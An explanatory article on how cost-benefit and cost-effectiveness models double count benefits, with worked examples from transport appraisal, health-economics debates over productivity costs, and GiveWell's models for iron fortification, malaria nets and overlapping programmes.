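# Double counting of benefits in cost-effectiveness models

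## What double counting is and how cost-benefit analysis avoids it

Double counting means entering the same gain to the same people more than once in a model that adds up a programme's benefits, which makes the total too high. The usual textbook case is a new road that saves drivers time and, because of that, raises the price of nearby houses. An analyst who adds the rise in house prices to the value of the time saved has counted one improvement twice. The two figures come from different sources, a traffic model and property sales, so they look unrelated and the mistake is easy to make.

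Cost-effectiveness analysis compares a programme's cost with how much of some outcome it produces, such as dollars per case of malaria prevented. Cost-benefit analysis values all gains and losses in money and adds them up. A model with one outcome has little room for double counting. The risk rises when the model includes a second channel (a route by which the programme helps people, usually one line of benefits in the model), because the modeller then has to decide whether the lines overlap.

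The basic units of health used in these models already combine length of life with quality of life. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life weighted by how healthy it is, so a year at half of full health counts as 0.5. A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. The illness part is measured in years lived with disability (YLDs), which depend on a disability weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how much health a condition takes away. Someone who spends four years with a condition of weight 0.25 and then dies ten years early loses one YLD and ten years of life, for a total of eleven DALYs. An analyst who reports the DALYs a programme averts and then adds a separate value for the deaths it averts has double counted, because the DALYs already include those deaths.

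GiveWell is an American non-profit that researches charities, mostly in global health, and directs donors' money to the ones it judges most cost-effective. Its models add up different kinds of benefits, such as a death prevented and a rise in income, by expressing them all in one unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

Two entries are a double count only if they record the same gain to the same people over the same period. A road that shortens a commuter's drive and also makes a crash less likely gives her two distinct benefits, and a model that left one out would undervalue the road. Analysts can also measure one gain in two ways as a cross-check, for example from traffic counts and from house sales, as long as they don't add the results together. Costs can be double counted too. If a road budget pays for a noise barrier, and the appraisal also charges the road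 for the noise it would make without the barrier, the appraisal counts the same harm twice.

### The road and the houses beside it

Suppose a new road saves 1,000 households $1,000 worth of time each per year, forever, for a total of $1 million a year. At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar a year forever is worth 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … = 1/0.05 = $20 today, so the time savings are worth $20 million.

The quicker drive makes each house worth $20,000 more to buyers, who will bid against each other until the price has risen by about that much. Over 1,000 houses, the increase comes to $20 million. Adding it to the time savings gives $40 million.

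The road's benefit is $20 million, not $40 million. A household that stays has a quicker drive and a more valuable house, but it can turn the higher price into cash only by selling and giving up the drive. If it sells, it gains $20,000, and the buyer breaks even by paying $20,000 more for time savings worth $20,000. Either way, the gain is $20,000 per house. Counting that gain twice can change the decision to build. If construction costs $30 million, the road loses $10 million, but the double-counted total shows a gain of $10 million.

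The match between the two figures depends on three conditions, each of which can fail: a competitive land market, a project too small to change prices elsewhere, and no tax, monopoly, spillover or other distortion that drives prices away from true costs.

De Rus, Socorro and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-benefit analysis of transport projects*, describe the extreme case, in which workers are all alike and any number of them will move in, so landowners take the whole benefit of a transport project through higher land prices. If workers differ in productivity and in their demand for housing, they keep part of the benefit. House prices might then rise by only $12 million when the time savings are worth $20 million. Adding the two would give $32 million, but the total benefit would still be $20 million. Speculation can instead push prices too high. A difference between the two figures is therefore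 not evidence that they measure separate benefits.

A very large road also changes property prices elsewhere. If it draws buyers away from the next suburb, owners there lose, and the rise in prices along the new road overstates the region's gain. Spillovers are harder to handle because some are real extra benefits. Firms that can reach each other more easily may become more productive, and measuring time savings doesn't capture all of this gain because part of it goes to firms that never use the road. But new offices along a road may also have moved there from across town. De Rus and colleagues advise analysts to assume that these wider benefits are absent or unimportant for small projects, and to study them only for large ones. They accept that this will sometimes omit a real effect, because such studies may often measure the final result of direct benefits already counted.

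### Price cuts and taxes

The same confusion arises outside housing. Suppose a bus company finds a way to save $2 a trip on 100,000 trips a year, or $200,000 a year. That sum goes to the company's owners if it keeps its fares the same, or to its passengers if it cuts fares by $2. An appraisal that lists both "lower operating costs, $200,000" and "cheaper fares, $200,000" counts the same saving twice, once as a gain to the producer and again as a gain to consumers.

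De Rus and colleagues prove that a price change alone creates no net benefit. If the price changes by dp, consumers who buy x units gain −x·dp and producers who sell those units gain x·dp, so the gains sum to zero. A fare cut that saves no time or resources only moves money from producers to consumers.

Taxes can lead to a similar error. A tax is what economists call a transfer, a payment that buys no good or service. Counting it as revenue for the government but not as a loss to the taxpayer overstates the total benefit. The mistake here is a missing loss, while in the bus example it is a repeated gain, but both make the total wrong because the entries no longer offset each other. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, allows analysts either to leave transfers out or to enter them as both a cost to the payer and a benefit to the recipient. The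 net value is the same either way, but the ratio of benefits to costs differs. For example, a project with benefits of £30 million and costs of £20 million has a ratio of 1.5. Adding a £10 million transfer to each side lowers the ratio to 40/30, or 1.33, while the net gain stays at £10 million.

Fraud is a deliberate exception. The government prefers analysts to include the public money lost and exclude the fraudster's gain, which is a judgement about whose gains should count.

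### Two sets of books

Cost-benefit analysis avoids these errors by sticking to one system of accounts from start to finish. De Rus and colleagues set out two valid systems. The analyst can go group by group and add up each group's surplus: for consumers, the value they get above what they pay; for firms, revenue minus costs; and so on for workers, landowners, taxpayers and the rest of society, who bear effects such as pollution. Or the analyst can ignore who gets what, and add up only the change in what people are willing to pay and the change in real resources used, such as time, labour and steel. In symbols, with Δ for "change in":

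ΔW = ΔCS + ΔOS + ΔLS + ΔRS + ΔGS + ΔE = ΔWTP − ΔResources

W is social welfare and WTP is willingness to pay. The six terms in the middle are the surpluses of consumers, owners of capital, workers, landowners, taxpayers and the rest of society. In the middle expression, fares, taxes and rents are added for one group and subtracted for another, so they cancel, and they do not appear in the expression on the right.

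To show that the two accounts agree, the economists appraise a stylised high-speed railway on a 400 km corridor, with numbers roughly based on a Spanish line. Construction takes five years, the appraisal covers thirty, and the discount rate is 3%. The railway leaves society worse off by the same amount in both accounts.

| Surplus of each group | € billion | Willingness to pay and resources | € billion |
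|---|---|---|---|
| Rail users | 1.25 | Time savings | 2.05 |
| Owners of capital | −4.60 | Costs saved on other transport | 4.06 |
| Taxpayers | 0.75 | Fewer accidents | 0.72 |
| Rest of society (fewer accidents) | 0.72 | Building the line | −4.76 |
| | | Running and maintaining the line | −0.77 |
| | | Buying trains | −0.32 |
| | | Running and maintaining trains | −2.86 |
| **Total** | **−1.88** | **Total** | **−1.88** |

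An analyst working down the right-hand column might reasonably think something is missing, since rail users and taxpayers both gain and neither has a line. Adding the users' €1.25 billion reduces the loss to €0.63 billion, and adding the taxpayers' €0.75 billion as well turns it into a profit of about €0.12 billion. Each number is correct in its own column, but mixing the columns counts both gains twice, because the users' gain was already part of the time savings and the taxpayers' gain was already spread across the other lines.

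Double counting can be harder to spot in labour costs. Suppose the railway hires an unemployed worker for 100, of which 20 goes in income tax, and the worker gives up 30 in unemployment benefit. By the economists' formula, the cost to society is the worker's lost free time, worth 100 − 20 − 30 = 50, which they call the shadow price. In the group-by-group account, the employer pays 100 and taxpayers gain 50, made up of 20 in tax and 30 in benefit they no longer pay, so the net cost is again 50. An analyst who uses the shadow price and also credits taxpayers with their 50 deducts the tax and benefit twice, which brings the net cost of the labour to zero. The economists' rule is therefore to use shadow prices only in the resource account.

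They add that land prices are a third possible measure, valid under restrictive conditions, and warn against combining it with either of the others. They see a use for comparing the different accounts when the data allow it, because a difference in the totals means there is a mistake somewhere.

### A dissent on house prices

Per-Olov Johansson disputes the common claim that adding property values to time savings is double counting. In *On the evaluation of large projects in closed and open economies*, a chapter from a University of Las Palmas project, he argues that an appraisal can include effects outside the main market as long as it also includes every gain and loss that goes with them.

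In the house-price example, the road raises prices by $20 million, so sellers gain $20 million. Buyers lose $20 million by paying the higher prices, but gain time worth $20 million. The three entries sum to $20 million, which is the correct total. The $40 million figure is wrong because it includes the sellers' gain but omits the buyers' loss. Johansson notes that when the stock of houses is fixed, a price rise is simply redistribution.

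A general method for avoiding double counting is to change prices from their old levels to their new ones one market at a time. For a new railway, the analyst first values the change for rail passengers while holding all other prices at their old levels. The analyst then values the change in the competing bus or air market with rail at its new price, and finally the change in the housing market with both transport prices at their new levels. The order affects the figure for each market but not the total. The analyst counts profits and tax revenue separately.

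This contradicts de Rus and colleagues less than it seems to. Their group-by-group account also has a line for landowners, and their model builds on Johansson's earlier work. They and Johansson disagree mostly about what analysts can do in practice. Johansson's version shows who wins and who loses, which a government may badly want to know, but de Rus and colleagues doubt that anyone can usually identify the final winners in advance. Johansson also says that the method has strict rules, and that an analyst cannot just read values off the demand curves from before or after the project. In a numerical example of a related shortcut, using the earlier curve overstated the benefit by 15% and using the later one understated it by about 6%.

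By his argument, someone checking a model can't treat a line for house prices as proof of an error, but the model very probably contains one if it includes no matching loss to buyers.

### What official guidance asks for

Several rules in the 2026 Green Book, which the UK government last updated on 5 February 2026, each prevent some forms of double counting, though it has no rule by that name. Besides the treatment of transfers, analysts must take taxes and subsidies out of market prices. They should normally assume that every new job goes to someone leaving another job, so that they don't count "jobs created" as a benefit on top of the service the workers provide. They may not count the further rounds of consumer spending that public spending sets off.

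Another rule covers projects that are parts of a larger programme. The government's example is a railway extension made up of stations, track and signals. An analyst appraising the signals should leave out the railway's benefits and should not assign the signals a share of them. The government's reason is that these benefits do not help anyone choose between signalling systems. The rule also prevents the benefits from being counted three times, once in each part's appraisal.

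Under the manual, analysts also count both the resources that lower energy use frees for other purposes and the resulting cut in greenhouse gas emissions. These gains are separate, so including both is not double counting.

England's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) does name the error. In the third edition of its appraisal guide, dated March 2025, it writes that it is "essential that there is no double counting of impacts" (MHCLG, 2025). MHCLG has since issued a fourth edition, last updated on 18 February 2026.

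Transport economists usually count time savings and leave out land prices, but the ministry's 2025 method for new housing starts from land values. In its worked example, homes on a former industrial site sell for 300. Building them costs 130, fees are 30 and a normal profit is 40, so a developer will pay up to 100 for the land. The land was worth 50 before, so the private benefit of the development is the uplift of 50. If the new residents enjoy living near a park, they have already paid for that in the price of their homes, and adding their enjoyment as a separate benefit would count it twice.

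MHCLG has analysts sort the remaining effects by asking who each one affects. Effects on people or firms moving in are probably already included in the land price. Effects on those already there, or on society at large, are not, so analysts need to count them separately. Congestion can fall into both groups. A firm choosing a site bids less for the land because of the traffic its own staff will face, but it doesn't consider the delay it causes everyone else.

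For regeneration schemes that meet set conditions, the ministry also uses the rise in the value of existing homes to estimate the benefit to the surrounding area, which it calls "placemaking". For a scheme of 250 to 500 homes in a part of the north of England with a low rate of development, the rise is 2.76%. Because this rise already reflects improvements to the neighbourhood, the ministry's list of possible impacts includes landscape improvements only "if not in placemaking".

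## Counting a health gain and the income it brings

An illness can reduce both a person's health and her income, and a treatment that works restores both. A model can count the two gains separately if its measure of health leaves out the effect of lost income. The weights in a QALY come from surveys in which people rate conditions on a scale from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health). Suppose someone rates a year of severe back pain at 0.6, but would have said 0.7 if she hadn't also pictured herself losing her job. Her rating is 0.1 lower because of the lost income, so an analyst who adds the wages of patients who return to work counts those wages twice.

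### The US Panel and the Erasmus group

Health economists have argued since the 1990s about where to put productivity costs, the value of work lost because people are ill or die. On one side was the US Panel, outside experts brought together by the US Public Health Service, who issued the *Recommendations of the Panel on Cost-effectiveness in Health and Medicine* (1996). On the other was a group of economists at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Pritchard and Sculpher (2000) set out both cases in *Productivity Costs*.

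The US Panel held that people who rate an illness already consider its effect on their work and income, so the QALY includes most productivity costs. It recommended that analysts add only the costs that fall on others, such as the tax lost on the patient's earnings and the employer's short-term cost of finding a replacement.

The Erasmus group replied that these surveys were designed to measure health, not lost pay. If the question doesn't mention money, only some people will think of it, and people with sick pay or insurance may lose little income. The group therefore wanted analysts to count lost production as a monetary cost.

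Sculpher and another economist, O'Brien, checked five standard health questionnaires and found that only the Health Utilities Index told people to assume their finances stayed the same. The other four, including the EQ-5D, had items about usual activities or paid work but gave no instruction on income, so the ratings may reflect a lot of lost pay or none. Milton Weinstein, who defended the US Panel's approach, argued that adding productivity costs in money risks a worse error than leaving them out. That is a reason to leave them out, but it isn't evidence that raters take lost income into account.

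The two sides also disagreed about how much production is lost to illness. The traditional "human capital" method counts a worker's gross wages until she recovers or reaches retirement age. The Erasmus group counts losses mainly until the employer finds a replacement, reasoning that someone unemployed will eventually fill the job. For all illness in the Netherlands in 1988, the first method gives 80.9 billion guilders, or 18% of net national income, and the second gives 9.5 billion, or 2.1%. Wrongly adding productivity costs to QALYs can therefore cause a large error or a fairly small one, depending on the method.

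The replacement argument also creates a problem for the US Panel. If a patient loses her income for ten years and her replacement earns it instead, society loses little production. But a rating that reflects her lost pay still includes all ten years of it, so the health measure includes her loss without her replacement's gain.

### Who bears the lost income

Magnus Johannesson, a Swedish economist, showed in 1997 that the overlap depends on who bears the income loss and on what the survey question tells people to assume. For example, if a worker who earns $40,000 before tax and $30,000 after tax is too ill to work for a year, society loses $40,000 of production, whoever bears the loss. The table shows how much of that loss an analyst should add in money terms, assuming that sick pay is untaxed and that raters know how much sick pay they would get.

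| Share of take-home pay covered by sick pay | Worker's own loss | Amount to add if raters thought of their own loss | Amount to add if raters assumed full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Half | $15,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| All | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If the worker gets no sick pay, an analyst who adds the full $40,000 to ratings that already reflect lost income counts $30,000 twice. Full sick pay removes the double counting, even if every rater thought about money, because the worker loses no income.

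Johannesson proposes telling people to assume that someone else covers all their lost income and medical bills when they rate an illness. Their ratings then reflect only health and leisure, so the analyst can add the full value of lost production without knowing anything about sick pay. Pritchard and Sculpher explain that medical bills can also be counted twice, because patients who expect to pay for treatment may rate an illness lower, and the analyst may then list the same expense as a cost.

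Leisure was less controversial because both the US Panel and the Erasmus group thought the QALY could capture it. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments allows leisure time to be counted only in sensitivity analyses, and only when the health ratings don't already capture it, according to *Measuring, valuing, and incorporating patient and caregiver productivity costs in economic evaluations*.

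### Testing what raters assume

*QALY and Productivity Loss* (2013), published in *Value in Health*, tested the problem directly in an online experiment with 6,551 people. Each person rated one of eight health states under one of three conditions. Some got no instruction about income, some were told to take a loss of income into account, and the rest were told to leave it out because they would be compensated.

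Everyone rated their health state using a time trade-off and a standard gamble. In a time trade-off, a person gives the fewest years in full health she would accept in place of, say, ten years with the illness. An answer of eight years gives a score of 0.8. In a standard gamble, she gives the highest risk of death she would accept for a cure, and an answer of 20% also gives a score of 0.8.

Many people who got no instruction still assumed a loss of income, especially for the more severe states. Those who assumed a bigger loss also gave lower scores, by 0.02 to 0.04 for each additional 10% of income lost. If that relationship is proportional, someone who imagined losing 30% of her income would have rated the illness 0.06 to 0.12 lower, which would be a lot of double counting. But people who picture a worse illness probably assume both a larger income loss and a lower quality of life, so the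 income loss itself may not have lowered the score.

Comparing respondents by instruction avoids this problem, because they didn't choose which instruction they got. Scores did not differ significantly between people told to ignore lost income and people given no instruction. The researchers concluded that the double counting is negligible, and that the link between income and scores reflects more than lost wages.

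Although the result was not significant, a small effect is still possible because each combination had only about 270 people. Respondents may also have found it hard to imagine being too ill to work but still fully paid. Even so, the result supports the Erasmus group's position in practice. The US Panel was right that raters think about money, but telling them not to made little difference to their scores, so an analyst who adds lost wages to QALYs probably double counts very little.

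Patil, Liljas and colleagues (2025) examined 7,800 analyses from 2013 to 2023 in *When Do Published Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Include Societal Costs?* Over that period, the share that included societal costs, which cover lost production, rose from 19% to 28%, according to Tufts Medical Center's *Despite Increase, Most CEAs Still Omit Societal Costs*. Including these costs made the results more favourable in 74% of cases, so any double counting will usually make a treatment look better than it is.

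### Longer lives and the value of a statistical life

The overlap is clearer when a treatment prevents a death. An extra year of life in a QALY stands for everything the person does in that year, including spending her pay. The US Panel therefore treated earnings during added years of life as already counted, whatever raters had in mind when they valued illness. Only the part of her production that goes to other people, mainly through tax, remains to be counted.

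If the worker in the table lives and works for five more years, the human capital method adds $200,000, while the US Panel's approach adds the $50,000 she pays in tax. Adding the tax isn't double counting because other people receive that money. The $50,000 is too high by the Erasmus group's reasoning, since an unemployed person would have taken over the job and paid the tax.

Cost-benefit analysis has the same problem when it uses the value of a statistical life, the money value of preventing one expected death. Economists infer this value from what people pay for small cuts in risk. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $500 less pay for a job where their chance of dying is lower by 1 in 10,000. Together they give up $5 million, and on average one fewer of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million.

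The $5 million reflects what staying alive is worth to each worker, which includes what she will buy with her future pay. If she would earn another $1 million before retiring, an analyst who adds all of it to the $5 million counts her consumption twice. If she would pay $250,000 of those earnings in tax, the analyst should add only the tax, which makes the total $5.25 million rather than $6 million.

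*A cost–benefit analysis framework for preventive health interventions*, written for Australian governments, draws a similar distinction between QALYs, which generally leave out productivity, and surveys on the value of a statistical life, in which people may take their own income into account. Johannesson's remedy doesn't help when that value is estimated from the jobs people actually take, because no one can tell workers to ignore their future pay when they decide which risks to accept.

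### GiveWell's weights for health and income

GiveWell avoids putting money values on health, but it faces the same question. It assigns each outcome a value, called a moral weight. In its current list (GiveWell, 2025), doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1, averting a year lived with disability (YLD) is worth 2.3, and averting the death of a five-year-old is worth 134. GiveWell describes the weight for illness as the value of reducing suffering, and the weight for consumption as the value of being able to buy what one needs. As described, the two don't overlap.

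GiveWell derived the YLD weight from its weights for deaths. It took the value of averting a death at each age, divided it by the average number of years a person of that age has left, and averaged the results. For example, averting the death of a forty-year-old with about 37 years left is worth 86 units, or 2.3 a year. GiveWell left out children under ten because it gives their deaths a low weight relative to the number of years they lose. GiveWell (2020) introduced this method, which lowered the YLD weight from 3.3 to 2.3.

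Deriving the weight this way may count some income as a health benefit. A year of life is valuable partly because of what a person consumes in it, but someone who is ill for a year stays alive and keeps consuming. Nobody knows how much of the 2.3 reflects consumption. The death weights draw partly on a survey of about 2,000 people in Ghana and Kenya, and GiveWell wrote that it didn't fully understand the reasoning behind their answers.

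### Iron in Indian rice

In September 2024 GiveWell recommended up to $5.5 million to help the Indian states of West Bengal and Madhya Pradesh improve the iron-fortified rice they distribute. Too little iron can cause anaemia, a shortage of the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. *Nutrition International — Rice Fortification in India (September 2024)* lists the four main benefits in GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model.

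| Benefit | Share of modelled benefits | Who gains, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Less anaemia | 44% | People of all ages, now |
| Higher adult income for children who eat the rice | 44% | Today's children, as adults |
| Fewer deaths of newborns | 6% | Newborns, now |
| More capacity for physical work | 5% | Anaemic workers, now |

In the figures for West Bengal, the programme averts about 13,000 YLDs, which are worth about 30,000 units at 2.3 units each. The children's extra income is worth about the same. GiveWell measures it as a gain of 21,000 in the natural logarithm of annual income, summed over all the children. Doubling an income raises its logarithm by ln 2, or 0.693, so a gain of 1 equals 1/0.693 = 1.44 doublings, and 21,000 × 1.44 is about 30,000.

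The disability weight for anaemia determines whether the first line already contains some income. The weights come from the Global Burden of Disease, a long-running study of the harm done by illness and injury. Salomon et al. (2015) estimated them from surveys in which respondents compared descriptions of two people in poor health and chose the healthier one. Burstein et al. (2015) write that the weights should capture limits on what a person can do, not her loss of welfare.

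Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.004, moderate anaemia 0.052 and severe anaemia 0.149. The descriptions shown to respondents mention tiredness, shortness of breath and trouble with demanding activities, but not jobs or pay. That suggests the weights include little lost income, though respondents could still have imagined a tired person earning less. In *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Iron Grantmaking* (2025), GiveWell's researchers asked what the anaemia weights include and exclude, but did not answer the question. They had earlier found the weights fairly reasonable, though perhaps too high for moderate and severe cases.

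The two largest lines can both count, even though they have the same cause. An eight-year-old girl with anaemia is tired this year, and would be less tired if she got more iron. If the iron also helps her brain and body develop, she may earn more at thirty. These are different gains at different times, and she could have either one without the other. GiveWell uses the term "development effects" for the higher adult income that follows from better health in childhood.

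The evidence for the income gains comes from the United States, which began adding iron to flour and bread in the 1940s. GiveWell used a study of that change to calculate that each year of eating fortified food raised later income by 0.32%. It cut this by 96% because the Indian programme adds much less iron, then cut the result by 60% in case the study overstated the effect, which leaves about 0.005%. The figure is very uncertain, but including it isn't double counting, because the income gain is a separate benefit.

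### Working out the overlap

Suppose, for illustration, that a programme averts ten YLDs, worth 23 units, and also gives people 20 person-years of doubled consumption, worth 20 units, for a total of 43. If a quarter of the health value, or 5.75 units, is lost earnings that are also in the income line, the correct total is 43 − 5.75 = 37.25, and the original total is about 15% too high. Deleting the whole income line would be a bigger mistake, because it would leave only 23 units and omit 14.25 units of real benefit.

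The same correction has a smaller effect on the rice programme. A quarter of the anaemia benefit would be 11% of the total, and removing it would lower GiveWell's estimate from 11 times the value of giving people cash to 9.8 times. GiveWell usually wants at least 10 times for grants like this one, so the correction would seem to rule the grant out.

Lost earnings in the anaemia line can be double counted only if they also appear elsewhere in the model. The children's later income is a separate gain, so they could overlap only with the 5% for anaemic workers. Even if all of that 5% repeats earnings already in the disability weight, removing it lowers the estimate only to about 10.5. GiveWell's uncertainty about how many people the programme will reach matters far more, since it alone could put the estimate anywhere from 5 to 17.

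### What new evidence could settle

GiveWell's *Walter and Eliza Hall Institute of Medical Research — Grant for Iron Repletion* (2025) describes a trial in rural Bangladesh that could improve these numbers. GiveWell recommended $3.8 million for it in January 2025. The researchers plan to enrol 524 women with mild anaemia, 524 with moderate anaemia and 524 who lack iron but aren't anaemic. Each of these women will get either iron or salt water through a drip. Women with severe anaemia, probably about 57, will all get iron, because withholding it would be unethical.

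The researchers will measure fatigue, productivity, mood, thinking and quality of life after four and eight weeks. Since they measure fatigue and productivity in the same women, the results should show how much treating anaemia changes each, which would help GiveWell set the health line and the line for present work separately. The results won't show what people had in mind when they rated anaemia for the Global Burden of Disease, and eight weeks is too short to learn anything about children's adult incomes. GiveWell expects results after about four years. In *Podcast Episode 30*, recorded in May 2026, GiveWell said it was also considering historical studies of countries that introduced fortification, which could test the long-term income estimate.

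The other approach is to ask people directly how they value less anaemia against more consumption. The research organisation IDinsight tried this for GiveWell in Kenya and India in 2025. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that many people wouldn't name any number of families receiving cash that would make them choose the cash over a programme that reduces anaemia in children. IDinsight calls these results preliminary and recommends a different style of question.

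A better survey could replace both the disability weight and the 2.3, but it could also bring the overlap back. A woman asked what she would give up to avoid a year of anaemia will probably include the wages she expects to lose. GiveWell would then have to drop its separate line for present work, or use Johannesson's remedy of asking her to assume that her pay stays the same.

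## Overlapping outcomes and programmes, and how to detect them

Two lines in a model can also overlap when both measure health. A child weakened by malaria may die of pneumonia, and health statistics then show only a pneumonia death. GiveWell calls this an indirect malaria death. A model that starts from recorded malaria deaths has to add such deaths, but one that starts from all-cause deaths already includes them.

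### Indirect deaths from malaria

Seasonal malaria chemoprevention gives young children preventive medicine during the months when malaria spreads most. To estimate how many lives it saves, GiveWell starts from malaria deaths in the Global Burden of Disease, which assigns a single cause to each death. In *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention*, GiveWell raises that figure because it thinks malaria indirectly causes another 0.75 deaths for every direct one.

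GiveWell reports in *Guidance on Burden* (2025) that using the same 75% increase everywhere gave strange results in parts of Nigeria. In Lagos state, malaria directly causes about half of all deaths between the ages of one month and five years. Multiplying that share by 1.75 linked roughly 90% of deaths to malaria, which left very few for all other causes. In any area with a direct share above 57%, the total would have exceeded 100%.

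GiveWell now uses a smaller increase for indirect deaths where malaria already causes a large share of deaths. In Lagos the increase is about 40%, which leaves about 75% of deaths linked to malaria and lowers the estimated number of malaria deaths by about 20%. A 75% share is at least possible, but GiveWell hasn't researched indirect deaths systematically, so the true figure could be quite different.

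Each indirect malaria death is also a death from pneumonia, diarrhoea or something else. Counting it in a malaria programme's model is fine, but someone who adds up separate estimates for malaria and pneumonia programmes could count the same child's death twice.

GiveWell also warns about correcting the same data twice. Suppose a second source puts child deaths from all causes 20% higher than the first, and both sources agree on malaria's share. The second source's count of malaria deaths is then 20% higher too. An analyst who raises the estimate by 20% for total deaths, and another 20% for malaria deaths, ends up 44% higher instead of 20%. GiveWell solves this by comparing malaria's share of deaths across sources, not the number of malaria deaths.

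### The missing line in the bed-net model

In a review of GiveWell's 2022 models, the critic Froolow reported a "fairly serious error". GiveWell added 0.5 indirect deaths averted for each malaria death that preventive medicine averted, but it added none for bed nets.

GiveWell replied that this wasn't a mistake, because its estimate for nets was based on trial results for deaths from any cause, as it had explained on its blog. The trials are in a review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence.

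Suppose 1,000 children die in villages without nets and 820 die in similar villages with nets. The 180 children saved might include 120 who would have died of malaria and 60 who would have died of another illness that malaria made worse. The researchers don't need to know the split, because they counted deaths from all causes. Adding 0.5 indirect deaths prevented for each of the 180 would give 270, which is 50% too high.

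In 2023 GiveWell changed its method for malaria nets. It now estimates how many malaria cases the nets prevent and converts that into malaria deaths, so it adds indirect deaths separately. The line for indirect deaths that Froolow wanted is necessary in the newer model, though it would have been double counting in the 2022 model.

Vitamin A supplementation also needs no such line. In *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*, a podcast episode from April 2026, GiveWell said that vitamin A supplements reduced deaths from any cause by an average of 19% across 11 large trials.

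All-cause mortality results also account for children who escape malaria but soon die of something else, as Sempere (2022) notes. But they include only deaths during the trial, and the net trials followed children for 15 weeks to two years.

### Saving the same child twice

A frail child might survive this year because of a programme's preventive medicine, and survive next year for the same reason. If a model credits the programme with a full lifetime each time, it counts the same life twice.

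In *Are our top charities saving the same lives each year*, GiveWell's researchers estimated the size of this error for a million children who receive preventive medicine for five years. GiveWell's model assumes that the programme saves 2,500 different children each year, or 12,500 in total. In the worst case it saves the same 2,500 children every year, so the true total is 80% lower.

The researchers' best guess is about 11,100 children, or 11% lower. Most of the deaths would occur in the first two years of life, which leaves less time for the same child to be saved again, and the children at highest risk change somewhat from year to year. The researchers assume that 20% of the children saved in a given year had been saved before. If that share were 40%, the total would be 22% lower. Nobody can identify the children a programme saved, so the researchers based the 20% partly on what happens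 to children after a hospital stay for severe malaria.

### When two programmes prevent the same death

Suppose 1,000 children in a district would die of malaria this year. Preventive medicine alone would prevent 40% of these deaths, and bed nets alone would prevent 30%. Adding the two gives 700 lives saved. But if the medicine saves 400 children, the nets can save only 30% of the other 600, which is 180. The total is 580, or 58%.

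If one programme prevents a fraction a of deaths and the other a fraction b, together they prevent:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

The last term is the overlap. Here it is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 120 children whom either programme alone would have saved.

The Lives Saved Tool, a computer model that many countries use to plan health programmes for mothers and children, applies each programme only to the deaths that earlier programmes didn't prevent (Friberg and Walker, 2014, *Using the Lives Saved Tool as part of evaluations*). In one of the paper's examples, nets alone reduce child deaths by 3.7%, and treatment by community health workers alone reduces them by 7.9%. Together they reduce deaths by 10.9%, which is less than the 11.6% obtained by adding the two figures. The nets reduce the contribution of malaria drugs from 2.9% to 2.1%, but don't change the contribution of the workers' treatments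 for pneumonia and diarrhoea.

The same formula applies to risks. Froolow noticed that GiveWell had added a 10% risk of misused funds to a 5% risk of false monitoring results, for a total loss of 15%. Money that someone has already misused can't be lost again, so the right figure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%. GiveWell accepted the logic but didn't change its models, because it expected the correction to shift its estimates by only around 5%.

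The formula assumes that children who get the medicine are as likely as other children to get a net. Suppose the medicine cuts a child's risk by 80%, a net cuts it by 60%, and each reaches half of all children. Across all children, the medicine alone would prevent 40% of deaths and nets alone would prevent 30%, but their combined effect depends on how many children get both.

| Who gets the nets | Deaths prevented by both programmes | Share added by nets |
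|---|---|---|
| Children with and without medicine equally | 58% | 18 points |
| Only children without medicine | 70% | 30 points |
| Only children with medicine | 46% | 6 points |

Simple addition is correct if the programmes reach entirely different children, but even the formula overstates the total if the same keen parents seek out both. A model can have the right coverage for each programme and still be wrong about nets by a factor of three.

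Programmes can also interfere with each other, possibly so much that two together do less than one would alone. GiveWell cites a study in which an indoor insecticide killed 77–78% of mosquitoes when used alone, but only 55–59% when combined with a newer type of net.

### GiveWell's corrections for overlap

In 2023 GiveWell "red teamed" its four top charities by having staff look for flaws in its own research. About five researchers spent two weeks on each charity. In *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), GiveWell listed its failure to estimate overlap between programmes as one of four mistakes. It reported on its corrections in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025).

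In Burkina Faso, one correction to the estimate for malaria nets adjusts for deaths that the malaria vaccine prevents. Children eligible for the vaccine account for about 60% of malaria deaths, about 60% of eligible children will get it, and it reduces malaria deaths among vaccinated children by about 40%. The vaccine therefore prevents 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, or about 14%, of malaria deaths before the nets arrive. Ignoring this would make the estimate for nets about 17% too high, because 1/(1 − 0.144) = 1.17.

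Another correction accounts for azithromycin, an antibiotic that some countries give to young children to reduce deaths. It prevents some of the deaths that vitamin A would otherwise have prevented. GiveWell's follow-up puts this effect at about 15% in some passages and 20% in another. The calculation it cites supports 15% as the share of vitamin A's benefit that azithromycin displaces. The 20% may be the resulting overestimate, since ignoring a 15% loss makes an estimate about 18% too high, but GiveWell doesn't explain the difference.

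GiveWell now adjusts for another programme if it expects that programme to reduce the deaths or illness left to prevent by more than 10%. This keeps its models simpler, but small overlaps can add up. GiveWell estimates that programmes which prevent malaria deaths indirectly each make mosquito nets about 5% less cost-effective, and that together they might reduce cost-effectiveness by up to 20%. It leaves these effects out of its models because the figures are very uncertain and would rarely change the ranking of health programmes. It accepts that the effects could matter more when comparing health programmes with programmes that raise incomes.

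An analyst also needs to know which programmes the starting data already reflect. Malaria deaths in the Global Burden of Disease are lower than they would be without nets, because many children already sleep under them. For one group of Nigerian states, GiveWell therefore raises its estimate of malaria deaths by 47% to estimate deaths without any nets. It also lowers the estimate by 10% for preventive medicine and 13% for vaccines, so that it doesn't credit nets with preventing deaths that those programmes prevent.

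### Checking a table of benefits

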